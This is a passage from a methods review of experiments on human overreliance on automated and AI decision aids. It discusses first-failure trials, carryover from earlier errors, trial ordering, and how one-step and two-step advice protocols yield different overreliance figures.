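Excluding participants can change the estimate too, because inattentive people are probably the most likely to accept errors. If 10% of participants are inattentive and accept 90% of errors while the rest accept 50%, the overall rate is 54%, and excluding the inattentive lowers it to 50%. The preregistered *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* excluded the 6.5% of participants who failed an attention check. Researchers should say beforehand how they will handle failed checks, unfinished sessions and participants who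 never opened the advice.

Researchers should also plan the sample around the trials that will be left after exclusions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, filtering removed so much data that the researchers resorted to descriptive statistics for automation bias. If 200 people each saw one aid error and 60% of their first answers were right, a measure limited to trials with a right first answer would have 120 usable trials. Its margin of error would be about ±9 points, instead of ±7 with all 200.

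Sivaraman and colleagues preregistered an analysis of expert ratings on a seven-point scale, but after collecting the data they made the share of best-rated choices their main result because it was easier to interpret. They reported both analyses, and the conclusions agreed.

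## What does the aid's first failure show?

The first-failure trial is the first trial on which a participant encounters an error by the aid. Usually, the aid performs correctly for a while and then errs once without warning, and the researchers record whether the participant notices. The trial therefore shows how people treat an aid that they have only seen perform correctly. Afterwards they know from experience that the aid can fail, and may treat it differently for the rest of the session. Each participant can have only one first-failure trial, and if the aid errs during practice, it happens before the experiment begins.

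### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman designed the experiment in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) around single failures to answer an objection to earlier work. In the flight simulator used by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the automation missed at least two faults in every ten minutes, and critics thought this rate artificially high. If people became complacent only with automation that failed so often, the finding would matter little in a real cockpit. But the high failure rate could also have made people less complacent, because people who see a system fail every few minutes have good reason to watch it.

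Thirty-six students monitored automation in 30-minute sessions, and it failed once per session, either early or late. There were three tasks: a simple one, one that combined monitoring with other work, and one that involved only monitoring.

| Failures detected | In manual practice | With automation that failed once |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 83% | 42% |
| Monitoring combined with other tasks | 83% | 58% |
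| Monitoring as the only task | 100% | 88% |

Students detected fewer failures with automation in all three tasks, and they did worse when the failure came late in the session than when it came early. Complacency therefore persisted even when failures were rare. The drop in detection was largest in the simple task, so competition from other work cannot fully explain it. Perhaps people also find it hard to keep watching a dull task.

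Manual practice is an imperfect baseline. If faults came more often in practice than once in 30 minutes, some of the drop may be due to the fault's rarity, since people tend to miss rare things with or without an aid. A better baseline would be a group without automation who also had to find one fault in 30 minutes.

The percentages also suggest that each student met more than one failure. If the 36 students were split evenly over the three tasks, there were 12 per task, and no number of students out of 12 gives 88% (10 is 83% and 11 is 92%). Out of 24, however, 21 is 88%, 10 is 42% and 14 is 58%, which fits two sessions per student. If so, half of these failures were second failures. Students who missed the first may never have learned of it, though, so the second may still have been the first they noticed.

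Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the question to realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants caught a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants monitored worse when the automation was more reliable, when they had used it for longer, and when the displays were harder to monitor. They also trusted the automation more when it was more reliable.

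People's response to an aid's first failure can depend on what they have been told about the aid as well as what they have seen it do. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2021), Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues simulated air traffic control with automation that detected and resolved all but one of the conflicts between aircraft. They varied only the reliability that their instructions led participants to expect. Participants trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and they were better at catching the missed conflict when it occurred while they expected low reliability. First-failure results therefore depend partly on the instructions, so researchers should report the wording.

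### An aid that vanishes and an aid that is wrong

First-failure trials are useful for comparing different kinds of error. If an aid errs repeatedly, participants learn which kind of error to expect, and a difference between two kinds may reflect only how well they learned to expect each. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, avoided this problem by giving each participant a single unexpected error.

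Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process control task. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed, giving some participants no advice and others wrong advice. While the aid was correct, people who had it diagnosed problems faster and more accurately, with less effort. Both failures made them slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should show when it is less confident.

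The missing advice in this experiment differs from the silence that causes omission errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, students could take an empty message window to mean that nothing was wrong. Someone diagnosing a known problem who gets no diagnosis from the aid can see that it is not helping. An aid that wrongly implies all is well might do more harm than one that has plainly stopped working, so this comparison probably does not settle whether silence or wrong advice is worse in general.

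In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) explains that people handle the first failure especially badly because they do not expect it at all. The title refers to the idea that the more work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

One experiment in the talk tested this with a simulated robotic arm. Some people steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice with perfect automation, they completed six trials without an automation failure. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, and the recommended path led into a table. People supervising the autopilot did best on the routine trials but worst on this one.

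The researchers also gave the wrong coordinates to the people steering by hand, a comparison that Skitka's experiment lacked for wrong directions. But the robotic arm's hazard warning also failed on the seventh trial, so the result shows how people cope when two safeguards fail together.

In the talk's other experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was perfect for several blocks and then recommended a manoeuvre that would put one aircraft in conflict with another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, and the other half had only a view from above. The first failure harmed performance much less in the group with the extra display. Some of what looks like overreliance on a first failure can therefore be a lack of information to check the advice against.

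### Following a wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which participants could check all of the aid's advice. Engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They could click to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four of these readings were enough to confirm or refute a diagnosis. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random.

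The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group never had an aid. The other three worked without one for the first 40-minute block and then had one for three blocks. The aid gave all three groups a diagnosis. For one group it also listed the actions to take, and for another it carried them out once the student approved. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in the three blocks and then misdiagnosed a 19th.

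Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. One of the 14 students without an aid (7%) got the same fault wrong, so the aid was responsible for roughly 36 of the 43 percentage points. The rates for the three versions of the aid were 36%, 43% and 50%, but with 14 students in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Loss of skill probably does not explain why students followed the wrong diagnosis. In a final block, when everyone had to work alone again, the students who had used an aid diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start. They could still find faults, but many missed this one while the aid showed a different answer.

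### Three routes to a commission error

Most students were still checking the aid's diagnoses when it first failed. Students with an aid looked at about 93% of the readings they needed, even in the blocks where the aid was always right. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading needed to refute it, and the other seven had looked at only some of them.

Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because the numbers did not fit. Those who accepted it spent no longer than usual, as if the numbers did fit.

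Manzey and colleagues ran the second experiment partly to find out what these students had seen. It had 88 new participants, all using the version of the aid that also carried out the repairs. When a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and how they compared. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and their answers pointed to three different routes:

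| Route to the error | Students |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checking: did not look at all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Looking without seeing: looked at them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting: looked at them all, reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall every reading they had checked, compared with four of the five who accepted it after checking.

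An error count does not distinguish the three routes, which call for different remedies. Requiring people to open every reading before they approve a diagnosis would help those who check incompletely, but not those who look at the readings without taking them in. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not clearly explain why. This case fits the strong form of automation bias, which seems to have been rare here.

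The label "looking without seeing" may be a little too definite. Three of the four students in that row remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. If they had simply paid no attention, they might have said they did not know. The diagnosis may have led them to misread the number, or they may have reconstructed it afterwards from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Questions asked after the decision cannot distinguish these possibilities.

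### Is the second failure different?

The second experiment also varied what students had experienced before the critical failure. The aid diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before it failed at the end of the session. For half of the students in each condition, the aid also gave one wrong diagnosis at the start. They could hardly have missed this early failure, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

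| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the aid's first failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| It was the aid's second failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure made students much less likely to be misled by the next. Manzey and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.049, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. It agrees with an earlier experiment described in their paper, in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that students who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more carefully.

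The number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference to how many students followed the first wrong one. Fewer followed it after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse with experience, and Molloy and Parasuraman found that it got worse within half an hour. Students in the longer sessions may have become better at reading the system, which would offset any complacency, but with 22 students in each cell, chance could explain the difference just as well.

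A short run of correct advice may also be too little to justify trust. Someone who has seen five correct diagnoses and no errors cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate as high as 45%. After 20 correct diagnoses, the limit is 14%. In the earlier example, where checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 6.25%, people would need to see 47 correct trials in a row before the record alone justified not checking. People who stop checking sooner must be relying on something else, such as the instructions or a general belief that computers are accurate.

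### Does trust fall most after the first failure?

Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and distinguished between the harms of the first failure and those of later ones. They proposed that the first failure can lower trust and reliance more than later failures do, and called this the "first failure effect". According to Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Wickens and Xu thought the effect depended largely on what participants had been led to expect.

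In the 2021 talk, Wickens notes that people respond especially poorly the first time automation fails. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes the effect of this first failure as an anchor, meaning that it has a lasting influence on how people deal with the system. Manzey and colleagues' results partly support both claims. The students they tested were more likely to follow a first wrong diagnosis than a second, and those who met a failure at the start were still checking more at the end of the session.

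The evidence on trust fits the original claim. Manzey and colleagues asked students in the longer sessions to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It fell less after the second failure. But just before that failure, these students still trusted the aid less than students who had not yet seen it fail, so they had less trust to lose.

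Students who had experienced an early failure of the aid kept checking it more than other students did, even as their trust recovered. When the aid was right, they looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

The experiment cannot show whether reliance falls most after the first failure, because the simulation stopped at the second failure. Testing this requires measuring how often people check the aid before and after each of several failures, as Sanchez did.

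Participants in Sanchez's experiments drove a simulated farm vehicle with a system that warned of obstacles. They could check a warning, or the absence of one, by pressing the space bar to look out of the window, which briefly interrupted their work on a second task. Sanchez compared how many people looked in the 15 seconds before and after each error. Most errors had no dramatic effect. The first error produced a notable rise in checking when it followed 30 minutes of perfect performance, but not when errors began earlier. Many participants were already checking in the first minute, and Sanchez suggests that they expected too little of the system for an early error to disappoint them.

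Studies of trust in other settings do not agree on a first-failure effect either:

- In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people did 40 image-recognition trials with an aid and rated their trust after each. Failures changed trust more than successes did, and failures that led to a bad outcome lowered it further. This shows that failures matter more than successes, but not that the first one matters most.
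- In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, pedestrians in a simulator met a misleading signal from a vehicle on two trials. Trust fell considerably on both, to averages of around 2 on a ten-point scale.
- In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust in a robot fell after a block without errors and rose after people had experienced errors, which surprised the researchers.

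The first-failure effect on trust therefore seems to require high expectations, which a long run of good performance or confident instructions can create. Someone who starts out sceptical has little trust to lose. Sanchez describes supporting evidence from Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pump, in which a failure after a reliable period lowered trust significantly but one that followed other failures had little effect.

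### The first failure of a new kind

People who have seen an aid fail may still be unprepared for a different kind of failure. Sanchez gave some participants a system that mostly raised false alarms and others a system that mostly missed obstacles. The last error was always of the opposite kind. Only 17 of 140 participants (12%) caught it, whereas participants caught 54% of the other errors.

Participants had adapted to the errors they knew. Those used to false alarms had learned to check the window when the alarm sounded and to relax when it was silent, so they were unprepared when the system missed an obstacle. The unusual error always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to the gap. But the gap is wide, and adaptation fits how often each group had been checking.

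Researchers planning a first-failure trial should therefore check what kinds of error participants have already seen. One false alarm in practice would not necessarily spoil a trial that tests whether people notice a fault the aid misses. It could even make them less watchful by teaching them that there is no fault when the alarm is silent.

### The limits of one trial

Like any design with a single error, a first-failure trial gives one yes-or-no answer per person, so it cannot show how individuals differ, however many people take part.

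The result also depends heavily on the single error that everyone sees. In Manzey and colleagues' laboratory, the share of participants who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments with much the same simulator. It was 43% in the first experiment above and 20% in the second, and the paper cites 21% and 75% from earlier experiments. Training may account for part of the variation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the second experiment, that only students who passed a 45-minute practical test could take part. Rotating the error across several cases would show how much is due to the error itself.

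Surprise is harder to separate from overreliance. Someone who misses the first failure may have stopped watching the aid, or may have noticed the problem but not known how to respond in time. Wickens's talk distinguishes failing to notice a problem, failing to understand it and having lost the skill to deal with it. Researchers can make these explanations easier to tell apart by letting participants practise overriding the aid beforehand, and by recording what they look at as well as what they decide. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of 18 students had looked at all the right readings, which a simple count of errors would not have shown.

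Participants may also expect a trick, because they know that the researchers chose everything in the experiment. Manzey and colleagues tried to make the failure hard to predict. They told all the students in the second experiment to expect five 30-minute blocks but stopped after one block for half of them and after four for the rest, so nobody could guess that the end was near. They also hid the question about trust in the aid among 17 others.

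Suspicion would still lower the measured rate of overreliance. The students had been told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, which may be why they looked at more than nine in ten of the necessary readings. People using a familiar aid at work seldom get such a reminder just before it fails. After the main measurements, researchers can ask participants whether and when they had expected an error, and report the results with and without those who had. Asking earlier would warn participants about the failure.

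## Does the order of errors change later behaviour?

A participant who notices an aid's error may trust the aid less afterwards, check it more often or stop reading its advice. This is carryover, the effect of earlier trials on behaviour in later ones. A first-failure trial avoids it because the participant has not yet encountered an error. In a session with several errors, the acceptance rate depends on when the errors occur as well as how many there are.

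Carryover also depends on whether participants find out that the advice was wrong. Suppose that in a session with four errors, participants accept an error 60% of the time before they know the aid has been wrong and 30% of the time afterward.

| Chance of accepting | No feedback | Feedback after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 60% | 60% |
| Second error | 48% | 30% |
| Third error | 41% | 30% |
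| Fourth error | 36% | 30% |
| Average | 46% | 37.5% |

Without feedback, people who accept the first error don't know that it was one, so they treat the second error the same way. Only those who rejected the first error become more careful. With feedback, everyone learns of the first error and becomes more careful. For example, if people accept 60% of errors at first and 30% once they become more careful, their average acceptance rate would be 60% in an experiment with one error, 46% in an experiment with four errors and no feedback, and 37.5% in an experiment with four errors and feedback.

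### Does a caught error change the next trial?

The obvious way to look for carryover is to compare people's behaviour just after they catch an error with their behaviour at other times. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) made this comparison in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the process behind the AI's advice). In each of 160 rounds, 377 people saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. They received no feedback, and the photographs came in random order.

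The researchers looked for rounds in which the AI seemed to the participant to have made an obvious mistake. A round counted if the participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, the participant changed their estimate by no more than five percentage points, and they had revised an estimate at least once before. On the next round, participants revised their estimate 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other rounds.

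The definition of an obvious mistake mostly picks out people who seldom revise anything, so the revision rate could be lower after a mistake without any carryover. Suppose that half of the participants revise 5% of their estimates and the other half revise 40%, whatever happened on the round before. If the people who seldom revise make 80% of the obvious mistakes, the revision rate after a mistake will be 12% (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40), compared with an average of 22.5% over all rounds. This gap is about as large as the one in the experiment.

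To address this, Kovach and colleagues compared participants with themselves and adjusted for the round, the AI's recommendation and the participant's initial estimate. The gap in how often people revised shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The average movement towards the AI's recommendation was 0.7 points smaller after a mistake, a statistically significant but tiny difference (p = 0.021).

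These participants also got no feedback, so they were reacting to disagreements with the AI rather than to known errors. Their initial judgements were right 62% of the time and the AI was right 76% of the time, so the AI was probably correct in some of the rounds where it seemed obviously mistaken. An experiment that told participants the person's real age might find more carryover.

### What does an opening run of correct advice contribute?

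Some researchers use carryover deliberately by starting with correct advice to make the aid credible. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
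| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was about 60 points for the inexperienced radiologists, 57 for the moderately experienced and 37 for the very experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* includes this experiment in its evidence of harm from AI, but says that such evidence comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the effects are.

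The opening run of ten correct answers could have contributed a lot to the drop. An aid that is wrong on 30% of cases, as this one was on the last 40, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who began by thinking every accuracy equally likely, and who treated those ten answers as representative, would put the chance of the next one being right at about 92% (11 ÷ 12).

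The first ten suggestions were correct, but the radiologists may not have judged them all to be. They rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, so they rejected about one correct suggestion in five. If they did the same at the start, the aid would have appeared to make about two mistakes in the first ten cases. Every radiologist had the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much it affected later behaviour. Testing that would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included, say, three errors, followed by the same 40 mammograms.

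*Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind with 2,784 participants, who checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. For some participants the AI's first three figures were all correct, and for others all three were wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how well they did. The experiment could detect effects, because participants accepted more wrong figures when flagging one also required them to type in the right value.

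Three items may be too few to change people's existing opinion of AI. Suppose someone trusts the AI as if they had already seen it get nine cases out of ten right. Three correct figures would raise their estimate of its accuracy to 92% (12 ÷ 13), and three wrong ones would lower it to 69% (9 ÷ 13). If they trusted it as if they had seen it get 90 out of 100 right, the estimates would be 90% and 87%. Participants' attitudes to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance.

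The wrong figures could also have lowered trust only among people who noticed them, since participants who accepted all three had the same impression of the AI as those who saw three correct ones. The result is therefore good evidence that a short opening run matters little in this kind of checking task, but it doesn't show how ten correct suggestions would affect a radiologist.

### Errors in the first half, the second half or throughout

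Sanchez varied when errors occurred during an hour of driving. The 120 participants, half aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, drove the simulated farm vehicle with its obstacle warning system for 240 periods of 15 seconds. The system erred in 11 of these periods, so it was right 95.4% of the time for every participant. One group met all the errors in the first half hour, one met them all in the second, and one had them spread over the hour.

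Feedback made the errors easy to notice. Participants saw a message showing whether they had avoided an obstacle, hit one or swerved for no reason, and a counter showing how much land they had lost through their mistakes. They had also experienced one missed obstacle and one false alarm during practice, so even the group whose system made no errors in the first half hour knew that it could fail.

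At the end of the hour, the group with late errors trusted the system less than the other two groups did and thought it less reliable. Sanchez attributes this to the recency of the errors. But the time since the last error can't be the whole explanation, because the last error came at minute 58 both for this group and for the group with errors throughout. The recent error rate did differ. In the last half hour, the system erred in about 9% of periods for the group with late errors and in roughly half as many for the group with errors throughout. Sanchez also suggests that half an hour of perfect performance may have raised expectations, which the later errors then disappointed. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the higher recent error rate from that of the perfect start, because the group with late errors had both.

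The group with errors throughout looked out of the window most over the hour, although it trusted the system more at the end than the group with late errors did.

Carryover could also last a long time. Younger participants who had mostly false alarms in the first half hour still checked most alarms in the second half hour, when the system made no errors. Each combination of age, error type and position had only ten people, so these finer patterns are less certain than the difference in trust.

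Earlier studies disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers and automation failures, attributes the disagreement to methods, and notes that the study in which late failures did more harm measured trust by questionnaire after the session. People answering a questionnaire at the end probably give extra weight to whatever happened last. Researchers can avoid this by asking about trust several times during the session, although the questions may remind people to be careful.

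### Advice that gets worse and then recovers

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories. They either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Participants sorted 216 images alone, then sorted them again on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks of 24 images. The chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three.

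The researchers measured performance with d′, which shows how well people tell two categories apart, regardless of which one they favour when unsure. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and higher values mean greater accuracy. Participants averaged 0.95 without advice. With advice, they scored about 2.0 while it was good, 1.3 to 1.4 while it was bad, and 2.0 again once its quality recovered.

Peters and Scharlau expected people to do better after the bad phase than before it, because they would have learned to reject wrong advice. This did not happen, and people didn't reject the good advice out of lingering distrust either. Participants got feedback on whether they were right during practice, but the paper describes none on the main trials, so they may not have noticed many of the errors.

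Equal scores before and after the bad phase don't fully rule out a lasting effect, because no group had advice that was 90% accurate throughout. If people normally grow less careful over 216 images, the bad phase might have made them more careful by just enough to cancel this out.

The results on trust are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, while its results section and conclusion report the opposite. The conclusion's version is more plausible, but the signs of the published regression coefficients fit the abstract, at least if higher ratings mean more trust. Recalculating the averages from the public data could settle the question. Until then, the finding that performance recovered is much more reliable than any claim about trust.

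### Do long experiments create the overreliance they measure?

Carryover can occur without errors, because a participant who has judged 40 similar cases may be tired, bored or used to the aid. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) that experiments on AI advice commonly have 20 to 50 tasks in a row, unlike many real decisions. If people stop thinking as the series goes on, researchers who run such experiments may be measuring the effect of their own design.

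Zhang and colleagues tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI model's prediction appeared above each biography. The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each block. They randomised the order of the blocks and of the tasks within them. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. Half of the conditions included explanations of the predictions.

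In the single session, the share of people who agreed with the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, from a fitted 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Over the same session, the time spent on each task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

The rise isn't large enough to explain most of the overreliance, though. The fitted average over all ten blocks is about 53%, only some seven points above the first block. Researchers who stopped after five tasks would still have found that nearly half of the participants agreed with the wrong prediction. (The experiment had no unaided baseline, so some of this agreement may not be overreliance.)

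The researchers compared one long session with ten short ones to test whether the length of the series caused the rise. If it did, people in short sessions should have followed fewer errors, but they didn't. Participants' overall rates did not differ significantly between the two designs (p = 0.21). A comparison of block averages found that people in short sessions followed more errors, by about 11 points at the start (p < 0.001). The comparison of participants is more trustworthy, because each condition had only about 12 people and a few trusting ones could have raised the average in every block.

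Zhang and colleagues suspect that the short sessions did not make the work less tiring. Participants complained about the number of sessions and may have done them on small phone screens. The researchers also acknowledge that people might come to trust an AI over time however the tasks are arranged, in which case the rise would occur at work too. Their experiment is good evidence that people's behaviour changed during the series, but it does not show why.

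Reliance on advice does not always rise over a long series of rounds. Kovach and colleagues found no change in how people used the advice between the first 80 rounds and the last 80. Participants had to give their own estimate before each piece of advice and could rest after every 20 rounds, and either of these could have kept them attentive.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of trials for each participant. No case then always comes early or late, so fatigue and carryover don't consistently affect the same cases. Randomising spreads carryover across cases but does not remove it. In a session of 20 trials with four errors in random positions, 51% of participants will meet an error in the first three trials, while a few will meet none until the second half. Participants therefore have quite different experiences of the same aid, which makes the results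 noisier. Researchers can keep errors out of the first few trials, but then everyone starts with a run of correct advice.

Counterbalancing uses a fixed set of orders, chosen so that each condition or case appears equally often in each position. It works well if carryover is the same in every direction, but it can mislead if it isn't. Suppose researchers compare two interfaces, and people accept 50% of errors with the plain one and 40% with one that includes warnings. If everyone uses both, and people who start with the plain interface become warier and accept 10 points fewer errors on the second, the results will be:

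| Errors accepted | Plain interface | Interface with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the plain interface first | 50% | 30% |
| People who used the warnings first | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 35% |

The true difference is 10 points, but the balanced design gives an estimate of 15. Comparing the interfaces using only the data from each person's first interface gives the right answer but discards half of the data.

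Placing one error in each block, as Zhang and colleagues did, ensures researchers can measure acceptance at regular intervals. However, it makes errors more predictable, and an attentive participant who has just caught one may relax for the rest of the block. It also ties the number of earlier errors to the position in the series. Everyone who reaches the sixth block has met five errors, so researchers can't tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the errors or from the time spent on the task. Purely random positions allow them to separate the two.

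Without feedback, participants learn less from the aid's mistakes, which makes trials more independent. The effect is uneven because people who notice errors themselves still learn from them. Withholding feedback may also make the experiment less like work in which people eventually find out that the advice was wrong. Giving everyone feedback removes the unevenness, but each error then shows participants that later advice may also be wrong. Researchers who want to know the effect of feedback have to give it to only some participants.

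The clearest test uses separate groups that meet the same error at different points or after different histories, with each person measured only once. To test whether session length matters, researchers could show one group five tasks and another group the same five tasks after 45 others. This design needs a much larger sample. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 40%, it takes nearly 400 people per group if each person meets one error, which is too many for most experiments with radiologists.

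Researchers who cannot do this can at least analyse their results by trial position and report the acceptance rate for the first error separately. This needs no extra data if the order was random, although the estimate for any single position will be imprecise. They can also test whether acceptance falls with the number of errors a participant has already met, which randomisation determines. They should not use the number of errors the participant has already caught, because careful people catch more errors, and using it would repeat the mistake that made the raw gap in Kovach and colleagues' data look like carryover.

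## What can be measured when advice comes before or after the participant's own answer?

Researchers can ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, or show the advice immediately and use an unaided group to estimate what participants would have answered alone. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer first and four showed the advice together with the case, so some did both. The two approaches give different figures for similar behaviour, and researchers report nearly all of them as overreliance.

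### Advice shown with the case

In the one-step protocol, the participant sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Researchers record the answer, and sometimes the participant's speed and confidence. They do not learn what the participant would have answered alone, so they cannot tell whether the participant agreed with the AI because of its advice, as Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*.

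An answer that differs from the AI's is ambiguous too. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* answered differently from the AI on 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right on about two-thirds of those. The study calls these answers "overrides", but a participant who ignored the advice and made an ordinary mistake would be recorded the same way.

Researchers can fill part of the gap with an unaided group. Suppose an aid gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. In an unaided group, 25% choose that answer, and in a one-step group 60% do. The researchers can then report three figures:

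- The raw acceptance rate is 60%. It includes people who would have been wrong anyway.
- The excess over the baseline is 35 percentage points, which is the net increase in wrong answers due to the aid.
- The conditional rate, which *Beyond AI advice* uses for experiments without first answers, is 35/75, or 47%. It estimates how many of the people who would have been right without the aid were wrong because of it.

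Tejeda and colleagues build the conditional rate into a statistical model. They assume that people keep an answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability s. If a share b would have chosen the AI's wrong answer anyway, the share who end up with it is

b + (1 − b) × s

Setting this to 60%, with b at 25%, gives the same 47% for s. Tejeda and colleagues estimated b for each person and image by having 60 people classify noisy pictures both with and without AI help. The switching they inferred with their model was similar in pattern to the switching they observed in a separate experiment, in which 75 people answered before seeing the advice. Their task had 16 possible answers, and in such tasks s describes everyone who would have disagreed with the aid, including people with a different wrong answer.

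The 47% is also correct only if wrong advice never corrects anyone. Some people who would have chosen the wrong answer may find the aid's argument for it weak and change their minds. Of every 100 people, 25 would have been wrong without the advice. If 5 of them are corrected, 20 remain wrong, so the aid must have misled 40 others to bring the total to 60, and the conditional rate is 40/75, or 53%. If all 25 are corrected, the rate is 60/75, or 80%. The two groups' answers show only that the rate is between 47% and 80%. Corrections on the scale needed for 80% are unlikely, so the true rate is probably near the bottom of the range.

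The unaided group must also be comparable with the aided one. If the people in the one-step group would have been wrong 35% of the time without advice, the conditional rate falls to 25/65, or 38%. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, but chance differences remain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error around the 47% is about ±14 points.

Researchers can sometimes find a comparison within the aided group. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and showed a red flag if this was at least 60%. The eleven radiologists who worked in one step reported 48% of the findings with AI confidence between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. The AI was almost equally confident in both sets,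 so the flag probably caused most of the gap. However, this method measures only what the flag added to the confidence figure, which the radiologists could also see, and it combines right and wrong advice.

### Advice shown after a first answer

In the two-step protocol, the participant answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to select the features that the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

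Suppose 100 people answer the earlier question in two steps. At first 75 are right, and 30 of those switch to the aid's wrong answer, so the conditional rate is 30/75, or 40%. The researchers can count these switches directly, without an unaided group. The margin of error is about ±11 points with 100 people, compared with ±14 for a one-step design that needs 200. If the 25 who were wrong at first keep their answer, 55 people end up wrong.

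| Measure | One-step group | Two-step group |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 60% | 55% |
| Excess over the 25% baseline | 35 points | 30 points |
| Conditional rate | 47% | 40% |

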